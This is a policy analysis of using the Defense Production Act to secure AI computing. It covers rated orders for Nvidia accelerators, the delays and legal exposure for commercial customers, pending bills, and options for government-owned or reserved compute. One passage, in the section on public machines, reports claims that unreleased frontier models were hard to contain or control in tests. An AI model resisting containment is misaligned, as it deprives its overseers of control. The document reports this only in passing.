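Representative Andy Barr of Kentucky introduced a bill in November 2025 that would directly connect the Defense Production Act to AI data centers. The *Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), H.R. 5927, would let the president designate data centers as "priority national defense projects" if they used at least 50 megawatts, mainly for AI. The Air Force's site would be large enough to qualify.

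The president could also designate power plants of at least 100 megawatts that were committed to supplying these data centers, along with the necessary power lines and fuel supplies. The plants would have to be able to run at least 85 percent of the time. Wind and solar plants would not qualify, even with batteries. This would exclude some of the projects that are quickest to build, and CSIS had recommended speeding up solar power and storage as well as gas.

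Federal agencies would have to review a designated project at the same time instead of one after another, and normally finish within two years of receiving a complete application. Opponents would have 60 days to sue. The government could lend money or guarantee loans for the power plants, covering up to 90 percent of a project's reasonable costs.

The bill would also require the government to compensate the owner of a designated plant for lost value and income if a later federal rule shut down or seriously impaired the plant for 180 days. The money would come from the Defense Production Act Fund, so a large claim could use up money meant for expanding production.

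The most important part for priority orders is a short amendment to the definition of national defense, which would add designated AI infrastructure to the Act's wording on protecting and restoring critical infrastructure. An agency could then argue more easily that building a commercial AI data center was a defense program, even if the military did not plan to use the center. If the government approved such a program, the builder might be allowed to put priority ratings on its orders for transformers, pumps and accelerators. Many companies could seek the same treatment, which would make the ratings less valuable.

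The bill was still in the House Financial Services Committee as of June 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 5927 (119th) Bill Overview*. Like H.R. 7688, it will expire unless Congress passes it before January 3, 2027.

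## What commercial customers would lose

An order for 100,000 accelerators would take about 5 percent of what Nvidia sells in a quarter. If Nvidia spread the shortfall evenly, its other customers would wait less than a week longer, but the smallest buyers could wait more than six weeks if the shortfall fell on them. An order for one million would take about half a quarter's output. Either way, customers would probably bear their own losses, because the Act protects the seller from lawsuits and does not require the government to compensate the buyers it displaces.

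### How many accelerators Nvidia sells

Nvidia does not regularly publish unit sales, so they have to be estimated from its revenue. It reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter ended October 25, 2026. *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* (Blackwood, 2026) notes that the company gave neither a shipment count nor an average price for its newest system, Vera Rubin.

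The research group Epoch AI estimates that computing hardware makes up 80 to 85 percent of data center revenue and networking the rest. It estimates that an accelerator costs $33,000 to $42,000 for the first version of Grace Blackwell and $38,000 to $49,000 for the later one. At 82.5 percent, computing hardware would account for $88.8 billion of the $107.6 billion, enough to buy about 2 million accelerators at $43,000 each. The extremes of Epoch's ranges give 1.8 million and 2.8 million accelerators.

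A second calculation gives a similar answer. Epoch AI's sales estimates add up to 1.03 million Nvidia accelerators for July to September 2025. Nvidia's data center revenue has grown 110 percent in a year. If prices had not changed, that growth would mean sales of about 2.2 million accelerators a quarter.

But prices have probably changed. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) reports that rising costs led Nvidia to revise its pricing strategy. If Vera Rubin accelerators cost much more than Blackwell ones, the estimate of 2 million is too high. It could also be too low, because Epoch's model counted about 15 percent fewer Blackwell accelerators through October 2025 than Nvidia said it had shipped. The true figure could easily be a few hundred thousand higher or lower.

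### The delay from 100,000 or one million

At 2 million a quarter, Nvidia sells about 22,000 accelerators a day. This table shows how long Nvidia would take, at that rate, to replace the chips that went to the government, depending on which customers lost them.

| Who absorbs the loss | Their normal supply per quarter | Order for 100,000 | Order for one million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All customers | 2 million | 5% of supply; 4–5 days | 50%; 6–7 weeks |
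| Blackwell buyers | 1.4 million | 7%; 6 days | 70%; 9 weeks |
| Everyone except hyperscalers | 880,000 | 11%; 10 days | More than a full quarter; 15 weeks |
| The smallest buyers | 200,000 | 50%; 6–7 weeks | Five quarters; 15 months |

The table assumes that output stays flat and that the government takes the chips as Nvidia finishes them. The Blackwell row uses TrendForce's forecast, in *Rubin Faces Delays; Blackwell to Drive 70%+ of NVIDIA High-End GPU Shipments* (2026), that Blackwell would make up 71 percent of Nvidia's high-end shipments this year. The row below it divides chips in proportion to revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of Nvidia's filing, lists revenue of $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from all other data center customers. The last row simply assumes that the smallest buyers get a tenth of the supply.

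With Epoch's wider range for Nvidia's sales, an evenly spread order for 100,000 chips would delay commercial customers by three to five days. An order for one million would delay them by about five to seven weeks.

If customers shared the loss of 100,000 accelerators in proportion to their orders, a company expecting 10,000 in a quarter would get 9,500 on time and the other 500 several days into the next quarter. Its later shipments would also be late until Nvidia's output grew faster than orders for its chips.

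Nvidia could take a while to replace the chips that commercial customers lose to the government. It expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter, but the quarter has an extra week, so weekly revenue would grow only about 4 percent. At constant prices, that growth would supply roughly 90,000 more accelerators over the quarter, nearly enough to replace the government's order, but Nvidia has probably already promised most of them to customers.

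If an accelerator rents for $4 an hour, customers waiting for 100,000 accelerators would lose roughly $9.6 million worth of computing a day, or almost $900 million over three months. Their net loss would be smaller, since they would not be paying to power the missing chips and could keep the purchase money longer. But an AI company that missed a product launch could lose far more than the chips' rental value.

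### Which customers would wait longest

The DPAS rules put rated orders ahead of unrated ones but do not rank the unrated orders, so Nvidia would have some freedom to choose which of those customers wait. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, requires a seller that loses part of its capacity to divide what is left in a "fair and reasonable" way. The shares need not be equal. A seller could, for example, have good reasons to finish a nearly complete cluster before starting another.

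Hyperscalers have the most bargaining power, and Nvidia would not want to damage its relationship with any of them. But they are also the easiest source of chips, because delaying one very large shipment could free enough to fill the government's whole order. They could cope with a delay better than most customers. Google, for instance, has its own accelerators, and Josh You of Epoch estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026. Each is about as powerful as an early Blackwell accelerator.

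AI laboratories that rent computing depend on how their cloud providers divide the loss among customers. Anthropic, for example, gets Grace Blackwell and Vera Rubin capacity through cloud companies, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. A laboratory might hardly notice if new chips reached its provider five days late, but losing machines it was already using would be worse. If the government took 10,000 of the 100,000 accelerators a laboratory was using for a 90-day training run, the run would take at least 100 days. If the government needed the whole site for three months, the run would stop unless the laboratory could find another site of similar size.

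Start-ups and universities often rent machines without a long reservation, and many use discounted "spot" capacity that the provider can take back at any time. Amazon normally gives two minutes' notice. A provider could take machines from these customers first without breaking a contract. Those who could still find machines might have to pay more. A university group with a $200,000 grant can buy 50,000 hours of machine time at $4 an hour, but only 40,000 if the price rises to $5.

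Hospitals would mostly be safe from an order for accelerators because their records and scheduling systems run on ordinary processors. Newer AI services, such as software that reads scans or drafts doctors' notes, would be at risk. A hospital might buy such a service from a software company that uses an AI laboratory's model, which runs in a hyperscaler's data center. The official placing the order could not easily see that the hospital depended on that data center. Patients lost access to the drug Tepezza in a similar way because of an order for vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services might be able to give the hospital's service its own rating, but only after someone noticed the problem.

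Foreign buyers might be the most convenient customers to delay, since they have little influence in Congress. Some of their projects are so large that the chips meant for one could fill the government's whole order. Nvidia is working with companies in Australia on data centers that could use up to 2 gigawatts by 2027, enough to power a million accelerators at about 2 kilowatts each, including cooling. But Australia is a close ally, and the United States would be asking allies for help with memory and foundry capacity at the same time.

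### The memory shortage

A government order in late 2026 would reach a market already short of memory. The market researcher Jon Peddie Research described a "global memory crisis" during 2026 that sharply raised component prices, and blamed it partly on "artificial demand shocks."

Nvidia has been reserving supplies far in advance. Its supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer. This helps its customers but leaves less for companies that did not sign early.

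If Nvidia filled the government's order by redirecting finished accelerators, it would need no extra memory. If it made 100,000 additional accelerators instead, it would need about 29 million gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, assuming 288 gigabytes in each. High-bandwidth memory uses roughly three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so the capacity needed for those accelerators could otherwise supply about 11 million phones with 8 gigabytes each. A million additional accelerators would use enough capacity to supply about 108 million phones, or around a tenth of a year's worldwide sales.

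This comparison is rough because memory makers cannot switch production immediately, but it means that phone buyers would pay part of the cost of a very large order.

### Why a delayed customer could not usually sue

Section 707 bars liability for damages "resulting directly or indirectly from compliance with a rule, regulation, or order" under the Act. If Nvidia delivered a start-up's accelerators six weeks late because of a rated order, the start-up could not recover its losses from Nvidia.

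The leading case is *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1976. In the mid-1960s, Eastern ordered about 100 jets from Douglas Aircraft, which later became part of McDonnell Douglas. As the Vietnam War grew, military orders took up engines and other parts, and Douglas delivered about 90 of the planes late, by an average of around 80 days. Eastern sued, and a jury awarded it about $24.5 million.

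The government wanted to avoid the appearance of a full mobilization, so officials often asked manufacturers to put military work first instead of sending them formal orders. The appeals court held that Douglas could rely on these requests as well as on formal ratings, citing both the Act and the sales contracts, which excused delays caused by government priorities. It threw out the award and ordered a new trial.

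The ruling excused only the delays that Douglas could show were caused by military priorities, and Douglas also had production problems of its own. Nvidia would likewise have to show that government orders had caused its delays. If the government took 5 percent of a quarter's output and Nvidia delivered a customer's order four months late, the rated order would explain only a small part of the delay.

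Relying on the part of the ruling about informal requests would also be risky for Nvidia. The decision binds federal courts in only a few southern states. Today's rules also specify what a rated order must contain, so a judge might be less willing to excuse a company that put the Pentagon first because of a phone call. Nvidia's lawyers would presumably ask for the order in writing.

A laboratory that had promised computing to its own customers would be in a less certain position. It would not have received a rated order itself, but section 707 covers losses that result "indirectly" from compliance. The laboratory could at least argue that its situation resembles that of Douglas, whose delays came partly from suppliers busy with military work.

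### Whether the government would owe anything

The government would pay Nvidia for the chips, but it probably would not owe the displaced customers anything. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate at less than the market price. During World War I, the government took the steelmaker's entire output. The Supreme Court denied the company compensation, reasoning that the government had taken the steel but had only frustrated the contract by making it impossible to perform.

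A customer with a stronger right to particular property might have a better claim to compensation. In *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government had taken over the electricity that a company at Niagara Falls could generate, which cut off the water to a paper mill. The mill's owner had a property right to that water, and the Supreme Court ruled that the government had to pay for it.

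Most cloud customers have a contract for a service, which puts them in a position like the steel buyer's. An AI laboratory that owned its accelerators, or leased specific machines or a specific building, could argue that it was more like the paper mill. No court appears to have decided how these cases apply to cloud computing.

The Act does not require the government to reimburse suppliers either. In *Hercules v. United States* (1996), companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under rated orders sought to recover the cost of their settlement with veterans from the government. The Supreme Court ruled against them, saying that section 707 provides "immunity, not indemnity." So if a foreign court ignored the Act and made Nvidia pay a foreign customer, Nvidia could not use section 707 to recover the money from the government.

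### What cloud contracts provide

Even without section 707, standard cloud contracts would leave most customers with little compensation. Amazon's customer agreement excuses failures caused by events beyond Amazon's reasonable control, including "acts or orders of government." It also generally limits damages to what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Amazon offers credits when its machines are unavailable for too long, but not when the cause is outside its control.

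The customer would usually stop paying for machines it could not use, but it would not recover the cost of a failed experiment, a late product or a more expensive replacement. Ordinary business-interruption insurance might not help, because it usually covers only losses caused by physical damage.

Large AI laboratories negotiate their own contracts, which are mostly secret. They could ask for the right to cancel, a refund of prepaid money or first claim on replacement machines. First claim on replacements would be worth more than a right to cancel, since a laboratory that canceled during a shortage would have to wait behind another provider's existing customers. The provider could also promise to take capacity from its own products first, though it could not promise to refuse a rated order.

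### How customers would react

The delays in the table assume that customers keep ordering only what they need. If they expected the government to take more chips, they might order extra. For example, buyers who need 2 million accelerators a quarter but expect to receive only half of what they order might order 4 million. Nvidia could not easily tell which orders were real, a problem one of GAO's experts warned about after the 2021 chip shortage.

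A small example of rushed buying occurred in 2026, when shipments of desktop graphics cards rose 10 percent in the second quarter, although they usually fall at that time of year. Jon Peddie Research thought consumers were buying before prices went any higher. Shipments then fell 9.9 percent in the third quarter, according to *Q3’26 PC graphics add-in board shipments decreased -9.9% from last quarter* (Peddie, 2026). This is consistent with early buying, but higher prices could also have put buyers off. AI companies plan more carefully than gamers, but they also have much more money to spend on chips they might need later.

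The president could use the Act's ban on hoarding by designating accelerators as scarce. The ban would be difficult to enforce, because a company with 50,000 accelerators in a warehouse could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was waiting for an electrical transformer.

Companies might also build more data centers abroad, where US ratings do not apply. A single brief order would probably not cause this. If a company thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that the government will take a tenth of its computing for three months, its expected loss is a quarter of one percent of its annual computing. Differences in electricity prices, taxes and construction times would matter much more to its choice of site. If the company saw a 10 percent chance each year of losing half its machines for a full year, the expected loss would be 5 percent, and a foreign site would start to look attractive.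 The United States could partly prevent this by refusing export licenses for the chips.

Rated orders could discourage investment in companies that rent computing more than in those that supply it. A chipmaker or data center owner still gets paid when the government uses a rated order, so it has little reason to build less. A start-up that relies on rented accelerators risks losing access to them and receives none of the government's money. Investors might prefer to back a company that owns its machines, or a larger one that its cloud provider would be reluctant to disappoint.

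### Whether anyone would notice a small order

Supporters of using the Act could reasonably reply that most customers would not notice a paid order for 100,000 accelerators. AI companies already face delays longer than five days. TrendForce reported in April that Vera Rubin was running late, and a data center can wait months for power. The Pentagon's routine rated orders also draw little public complaint.

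The industry's growth would also limit the loss to commercial customers. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue to rise 75 percent in the fiscal year ending in January 2028. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (Josh You) finds that the computing power sold each quarter by all the main chip designers has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Even if customers had already reserved most of next year's chips, the government's 100,000 would be a shrinking share of the total.

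Commercial customers would lose an even smaller share of computing time, because the government would draw on every installed machine instead of one quarter's production. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million Hopper and Blackwell accelerators outside China by October 2025, and it has sold millions more since. An order for time on 100,000 accelerators would use less than 1.5 percent of them.

This argument is strong for an order of that size if the government lets suppliers spread the burden, but much weaker if the order takes one site or one company's whole reservation. The Tepezza order was also small compared with the drug industry. Requiring the government to take capacity from several providers, or to give customers 30 days' notice when the emergency allowed it, would prevent some of the worst losses with little disadvantage to the government.

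The argument does not work for a government order of a million accelerators. Nvidia would lose half a quarter's output, which it could not hide in its normal delays, and customers would have good reason to expect another such order.

### The GAIN AI Act

Congress has also considered giving American companies priority over foreign ones, without the government buying anything. Republican Senator Jim Banks proposed the GAIN AI Act in 2025, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren supported it. Before exporting advanced AI chips to China or other "countries of concern," a company would have had to certify that it had given American buyers the first chance to buy them and had no backlog of American orders. The bill would also have barred the company from offering the foreign buyer better terms.

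| | Rated order | GAIN AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who goes first | The government's order | Any American buyer |
| Who waits | Any customer without a rating | Buyers in countries of concern |
| When it applies | When an agency places an order | Whenever a company wants to export |
| Who pays for the chips | The government | The American buyer |

The GAIN AI Act would have helped some customers that a rated order could hurt, such as start-ups and universities. But they would still have needed the money to buy the chips, and many rent computing instead. Amazon and Microsoft, which reportedly supported the bill, were better placed to use the bill's right of first refusal.

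Nvidia opposed the bill, saying the company did not deprive American customers in order to serve foreign ones. The White House also lobbied against it. The Senate included the proposal in its version of the annual defense bill in October 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December.

Part of the idea survived in export rules. In January 2026, the Commerce Department said it would consider licenses to sell Nvidia's H200 accelerator to China if the exporter certified that there was enough supply for American customers. The rule also capped sales to China at half the volume sold in the United States.

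Putting American buyers ahead of Chinese ones would do little to relieve a shortage in late 2026. Nvidia assumes no revenue from selling data center computing chips to China in its forecast for the current quarter, so there may be few chips to redirect. By contrast, Epoch AI estimates that China accounted for about 13 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2024. A similar share of today's output would be about 260,000 accelerators a quarter, more than enough to fill the Air Force's order without delaying any American customer.

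## Government-owned frontier computing or private laboratories

The government could avoid some emergency orders under the Act by arranging for AI computing in advance. Owning machines makes the most sense for classified work, which the government cannot quickly move to a commercial data center. Training government models to match the leading companies' would cost far more. For most unclassified work, the government could reserve commercial machines by contract.

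### Three choices

| | Own machines, run private models | Own machines, train government models | Buy AI as a service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the machines | Government | Government | Company |
| Who sets the terms for the model | Company | Government | Company |
| Skills the government needs | Running a data center | Running a data center and training models | Managing contracts |
| Example | Venado at Los Alamos | Solstice at Argonne (planned) | Models on Amazon's classified cloud |

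If the government owns the machines, commercial customers cannot outbid it for computing time, but a private developer can still restrict how agencies use its model and decline to supply the next one. Training its own model would let the government avoid both problems. Buying a service requires the least money up front, but the government then competes with other customers for capacity unless its contract reserves some.

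Dodge's public cloud would have put the machines in government hands, while the U.S.-China Commission wanted companies to build AGI under government contracts.

### What the Energy Department already has

Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, is the best example of a government machine running a private model. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper superchips, the generation before Grace Blackwell, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025). In its first year, scientists used it for research on materials, disease and the power grid. Los Alamos then moved it to a classified network, and by August 2025 it was running OpenAI's o3 model for the three nuclear weapons laboratories. The three laboratories planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and to guard against biological threats, among other things.

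Los Alamos National Laboratory already had the Venado supercomputer, but o3 was not running on it until about seven months after the laboratory announced its agreement with OpenAI. By then, OpenAI had released a newer model, GPT-5.

The Energy Department's newer machines belong to the Genesis Mission, a program Trump began in November 2025 to apply AI to science. Several depend on private money. Reuters' *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025) describes a deal with the chip company AMD for two machines, Lux and Discovery, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department hosts them, the companies provide the equipment and capital, and both sides share the computing.

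A similar partnership with Nvidia and Oracle covers two machines near Chicago, according to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne expands nation’s AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. Oracle agreed to provide cloud computing in the meantime.

| Machine | Laboratory | AI chips | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Venado | Los Alamos | 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper | Running on a classified network |
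| Lux | Oak Ridge | Over 4,000 AMD MI355X | Running |
| Equinox | Argonne | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Being installed in May 2026 |
| Solstice | Argonne | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Planned |
| Mission | Los Alamos | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Due in 2027, for classified work |
| Discovery | Oak Ridge | AMD MI430 | Due to start work in 2029 |

The status of the Argonne machines comes from the website gentic.news. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the date for Mission.

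Argonne wants scientists to use Equinox and Solstice to train "new frontier models and reasoning models for open science." Solstice would have as many accelerators as the Air Force's hypothetical order and would draw roughly 200 megawatts, which is large for a public machine but small compared with what companies plan. IFP, a Washington think tank, noted in 2025 that Microsoft reportedly planned a 5-gigawatt supercomputer by 2028, which would use 25 times as much power as Solstice.

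### The 2021 plan for a computing reserve

In March 2020, government agencies, companies and universities formed a consortium to give computing time to researchers studying Covid. It was working within a week because it borrowed the National Science Foundation's process for reviewing proposals. By October 2021 it had 43 members and had supported more than 100 projects.

The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) proposed a permanent computing reserve for future emergencies. The council, a White House body that coordinates science policy, compared the reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines agree to provide planes when the military needs them.

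The reserve would work as follows:

- Computing centers and cloud companies sign agreements before an emergency.
- A program office writes the rules for activating the reserve and holds at least one exercise a year.
- A separate federal body approves the activation rules and oversees the office.
- In an emergency, researchers submit proposals, and the office matches them with suitable machines.

The government could pay federally funded computing centers to install extra capacity for their ordinary work, on the condition that they give up much more than that amount in an emergency. For example, a center that needed 10,000 accelerators might get 2,000 more, use all 12,000 in normal times and hand over 6,000 in an emergency.

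The council estimated that the program office and its software would cost $4 million a year. The extra capacity would cost much more, about 20 percent of what each agency spends on computing.

The plan was meant to fix two problems with the Covid consortium. It had no formal agreements with its members, so it could support only research that scientists were free to publish. It also delayed other scientific projects by taking their machines and staff. Even a government that owns its machines would therefore have to delay some users' work in an emergency, unless it has spare capacity.

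The council wrote the plan about a year before ChatGPT came out, mainly for scientific problems such as modeling hurricanes and diseases. A reserve for frontier AI would also need agreements with the developers, because the machines would be of little use without permission to run the models.

### OpenAI's request for "strategic compute"

OpenAI made its own case for public capacity on May 26, 2026, four days after the New York Times reported the spy agencies' chip shortage. In a letter to the leaders of Congress, the company's chief global affairs officer called for "strategic compute," meaning a ready supply of chips, data centers, energy and technical staff for running the most advanced models (Lehane, 2026). He said this supply should be "dedicated, secure, refreshable, and available under government control." He cited Venado as a success but called it an exception.

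Lehane compared strategic compute to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency stock of oil, while acknowledging that the two differ. Oil keeps for decades, and the government can sell what it does not use. An AI chip loses value every year, and nobody can recover the computing time lost while it is switched off. The Civil Reserve Air Fleet is a better model because its planes carry paying passengers until the military needs them.

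OpenAI would gain from this spending because agencies with more machines could run more of its models. The letter did not specify a sum, but OpenAI had sought public help before. In fall 2025, Lehane suggested extending a 35 percent tax credit for chip factories to AI data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers* (2025). A letter published by the Senate Banking Committee accused OpenAI of asking the administration to use the Act for loan guarantees or grants for commercial data centers.

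OpenAI has an interest in the outcome, but its argument may still be right. The New York Times article, which relied on officials rather than OpenAI, supports the claim that agencies lacked suitable machines. Congress should still get its own estimate of how much capacity agencies need, and it could require that any machines it pays for be able to run several companies' models.

### The case for public machines

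Supporters of government-owned computing mainly want assured access in a crisis. Computing time was reportedly starting to run short at Amazon, Microsoft and Google in October 2026, according to LeMagIT's *Oracle AI World 2026* (2026). An agency with its own machines would not have to place a rated order, wait for an answer or displace a company's work. This argument is strongest for classified computing, as the spy agencies' chip shortage showed.

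Supporters also want the government to be free of a company's terms, a concern the Anthropic dispute illustrates. Owning the computers would not have prevented that dispute, because it was about the contract. To avoid such a dispute altogether, the government would have to train its own model or use one whose developer had released it without restrictions. Contracts with several developers would be a cheaper precaution, but they would not help if all the developers insisted on the same limits.

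A newer argument is that the best models may not be for sale. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some staff want to keep future frontier models for internal use. The government cannot buy a service that a company does not offer, and the DPAS rules normally let a supplier refuse an order for something it does not supply.

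A developer might agree to share such a model on a secure government machine, because the developer could limit who used it. But Axios also reported that these models had been hard to contain or control in tests. Moving one to a government data center would not solve that problem, and it would give another group of people the job of containing the model.

Security is another reason for the government to own its computers. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, according to the American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026). Companies that host federal systems must meet federal security standards, so the lack of such a rule matters more for the private services that run power grids or hospitals.

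Sharing machines with the military can also endanger commercial data centers. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Iranian state media said the strikes were meant to find out whether the facilities hosted American military or intelligence work. Separate government sites might give an enemy less reason to attack civilian ones. But one very large government site would be an obvious target, so the government would need backup machines elsewhere.

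Public machines have a clearer benefit for research. Microsoft has promised Genesis Mission researchers $40 million in cloud and AI credits over three years. At $4 per accelerator-hour, that would buy 10 million accelerator-hours in total. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reserves half of Lux for the Genesis Mission, or about 14 million accelerator-hours a year.

The American Security Project warns that a concentrated data center industry creates single points of failure for the whole country. Government-owned computers would reduce dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google but would do little to reduce dependence on Nvidia and TSMC, because the Energy Department's new machines use Nvidia and AMD chips, and TSMC makes the most advanced chips for both companies.

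### What public machines would cost

The government cannot match what the largest companies spend. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. These plans total up to about $740 billion, though not all of it is for AI.

By comparison, federal commitments to expand the program total more than $5 billion, according to *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026). The four companies spend that much in about two and a half days, and they spend as much as the spy agencies' $9 billion in four to five days.

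This is a strong argument against the government trying to outbuild the companies, but a weak one against it owning enough machines to run their models. At $43,000 each, 100,000 accelerators would cost $4.3 billion, less than 1 percent of the companies' planned spending. The building, power and networking would cost extra.

Whether owning is cheaper than renting depends on how much the government would use the machines. IFP estimates that a data center with Nvidia's H100 chips cost about $45,000 per chip to build. Renting one AI chip all year at $4 an hour would cost about $35,000, so owning would save money within about two years if the chip stayed busy. This comparison leaves out staff costs, and newer chips cost more. If an agency needs a machine for only three months, renting is much cheaper.

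Leaving machines idle is expensive because most of their cost is in buying them. Spread over four years, the $45,000 per accelerator comes to $11,250 a year, and IFP puts the cost of electricity at about 5 percent of that. Switching off 100,000 accelerators would save around $56 million a year while more than $1.1 billion of equipment and buildings wore out or became obsolete. The 2021 plan answers this objection well by proposing to use the reserve for ordinary research until an emergency.

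### Old chips and slow purchases

A government machine can also become outdated before it is paid off. By spring 2026, when Venado was only two years old, the newest ChatGPT needed chips a generation newer. The 43 members of the Covid consortium had just over 600 petaflops of computing power between them in 2021, while Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists 317 for Lux alone. (A petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second.)

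Older machines are still useful, as the National Security Agency found when it ran Anthropic's Mythos on them. The government could also replace a third of its accelerators each year instead of buying a new machine every few years. At a site with 100,000 accelerators, the replacement chips alone would cost about $1.4 billion a year. Congress would have to provide the money reliably, which is difficult under stopgap budgets.

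Lux shows how fast the government can move when a company supplies the machine. The partners announced it in October 2025 and said it would be running within six months. In July 2026, AMD expected the first funded projects to start in October, about half a year late. That would still be much faster than Discovery, which will take more than three years.

The Energy Department's largest AI machine, Solstice, will open with older chips unless the partners change its design. They chose Nvidia's Blackwell chips for it, but by fall 2026 Nvidia was already selling large numbers of its newer Vera Rubin systems.

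Officials would also have to guess what kind of machine they will need. The newsletter Hyperdimensional noted in 2024 that training a model calls for a different arrangement of data centers from running one for many users. It also expected the next large models to disappoint and doubted that anyone would need $100 billion data centers. Companies have since invested heavily on the opposite assumption. If they are wrong, their investors will bear most of the loss, whereas taxpayers would pay for a government mistake.

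### Who would run the machines

The government has a good record of operating very large computers. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2025) reports that it has installed seven flagship supercomputers since 2004, and that each of the last four was the world's fastest in its time. Its staff could probably run a private company's model, as their colleagues at Los Alamos already do.

Training a frontier model is a different skill, and the people who have it mostly work for a few companies that can pay them far more than a government laboratory can. Many are not US citizens, and Hyperdimensional asked whether a government project would be allowed to employ them. The project's leaders would also have to choose among the companies' competing technical approaches. A government model that fell a year behind would still let agencies avoid companies' terms, but many agencies would probably keep using the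 better private models.

Training smaller, specialized models is more realistic. A model for nuclear weapons research could use secret data that no company may see, and it would not need to outperform ChatGPT at anything else.

### China and the power of the state

Critics fear that a government program to build AGI would intensify the race with China, and that the United States might lose. Hyperdimensional quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought China could build power supplies and gather a million chips in one data center very quickly if its government decided to. A public American program might prompt China's government to do so.

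This is a reason to be wary of the Commission's "Manhattan Project," but it hardly applies to a few more machines like Venado. China was also investing heavily without an American crash program to respond to. IFP reports that the state-owned Bank of China had committed $140 billion to AI data centers by early 2025. It is hard to know how much more China would do in response to an American program because its leaders' plans are mostly secret.

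Government ownership risks concentrating state power. A government with its own model as good as Claude would not have needed Anthropic's permission for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Supporters of government ownership can reply that elected officials and courts should set limits on these uses, not a company's executives. That is a fair point, but Congress has not written laws for many of the new uses, so a company's refusal may sometimes be the only limit.

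Congress could attach conditions to the money for public machines. It could ban certain uses, require records of who ran what, and give an outside body the right to inspect them. These conditions matter most for secret machines running government models, and less for a machine like Lux, where outside scientists share the computing time.

### Reserving capacity by contract

An agency can also pay a cloud company to keep machines available. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security wants 10,000 accelerators ready at all times to defend power grids against hacking. At $4 an hour each, they would cost about $350 million a year.

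The department could cut this cost by letting the provider rent out the machines when the department does not need them. Customers would pay less and accept that they might lose the machines at two minutes' notice, as users of Amazon's spot capacity already do. If customers paid half the usual price and the department received the money, a quiet year would cost the department about $175 million.

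This arrangement is fairer than a rated order because everyone knows about it in advance. A company renting the department's spare machines could plan for interruptions, whereas the patients who lost access to Tepezza had no warning that a vaccine order could displace their drug. The contract could also fix the price and let the department switch to newer chips as the provider installs them.

If an agency can predict roughly how much computing it will need and can pay for it every year, it could reserve that computing and would not need to compel a provider to supply it. Many cybersecurity and intelligence tasks probably meet these conditions. The agency might still need the Act if an emergency required several times the reserved amount, or if the provider's own data centers failed.

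### Standby agreements

Paying to reserve machines all year for a large but unlikely emergency would be wasteful. The government could instead use a standby agreement like the Civil Reserve Air Fleet's. Airlines that commit planes to the fleet can compete for the military's peacetime transport business, and the Pentagon called on them in 2021 to help move people evacuated from Afghanistan. Cloud companies also want government business, so agencies could favor bidders that promise computing capacity in an emergency.

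If five companies each promised 20,000 accelerators, the government would have the same 100,000 that the earlier allocation example produced, without Commerce having to write an emergency plan first. The agreements would need to settle:

- what counts as an emergency and who declares it
- how quickly the machines must be available, and for how long
- what the government pays
- which customers lose capacity first

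Companies in a computing reserve might try to back out when their machines were most valuable. Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which builds supercomputers, advised the government in 2021 that members should not be able to opt out if they had what an emergency required. Yearly exercises would also help, because moving a model to unfamiliar machines and giving new users access can take longer than expected.

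Voluntary agreements under section 708 of the Act offer a way to do this without compulsion. Participating companies get antitrust protection and a defense against breach-of-contract claims if they broke the contract mainly because they carried out an approved agreement during an emergency. The Transportation Department already uses a section 708 agreement with shipping companies to secure cargo ships for the military.

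With standby agreements, the government would not need to compel companies in a short emergency if they kept their promises and the work was either unclassified or done at sites officials had already approved for secret work. The government might still need a rated order if the emergency outlasted the agreement, or an allocation order if companies that had not signed owned most of the suitable machines.

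### Shared sites with security conditions

At a shared site, the government and a company use the same data center under terms they agree on before it opens. At Lux, half the computing time goes to the Genesis Mission and half to paying partners. AMD uses part of the partners' half to develop and test its products. If the contracts allowed it, the government could borrow the partners' half in an emergency and double its capacity there without buying more chips.

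IFP has proposed a much larger version, called Special Compute Zones, for clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would help finance power plants and speed up permits. In return, companies would agree to protect their models against foreign spies. IFP argues that companies underinvest in security because each fears falling behind its rivals. Making security a condition of getting electricity would remove part of the disadvantage of investing in it.

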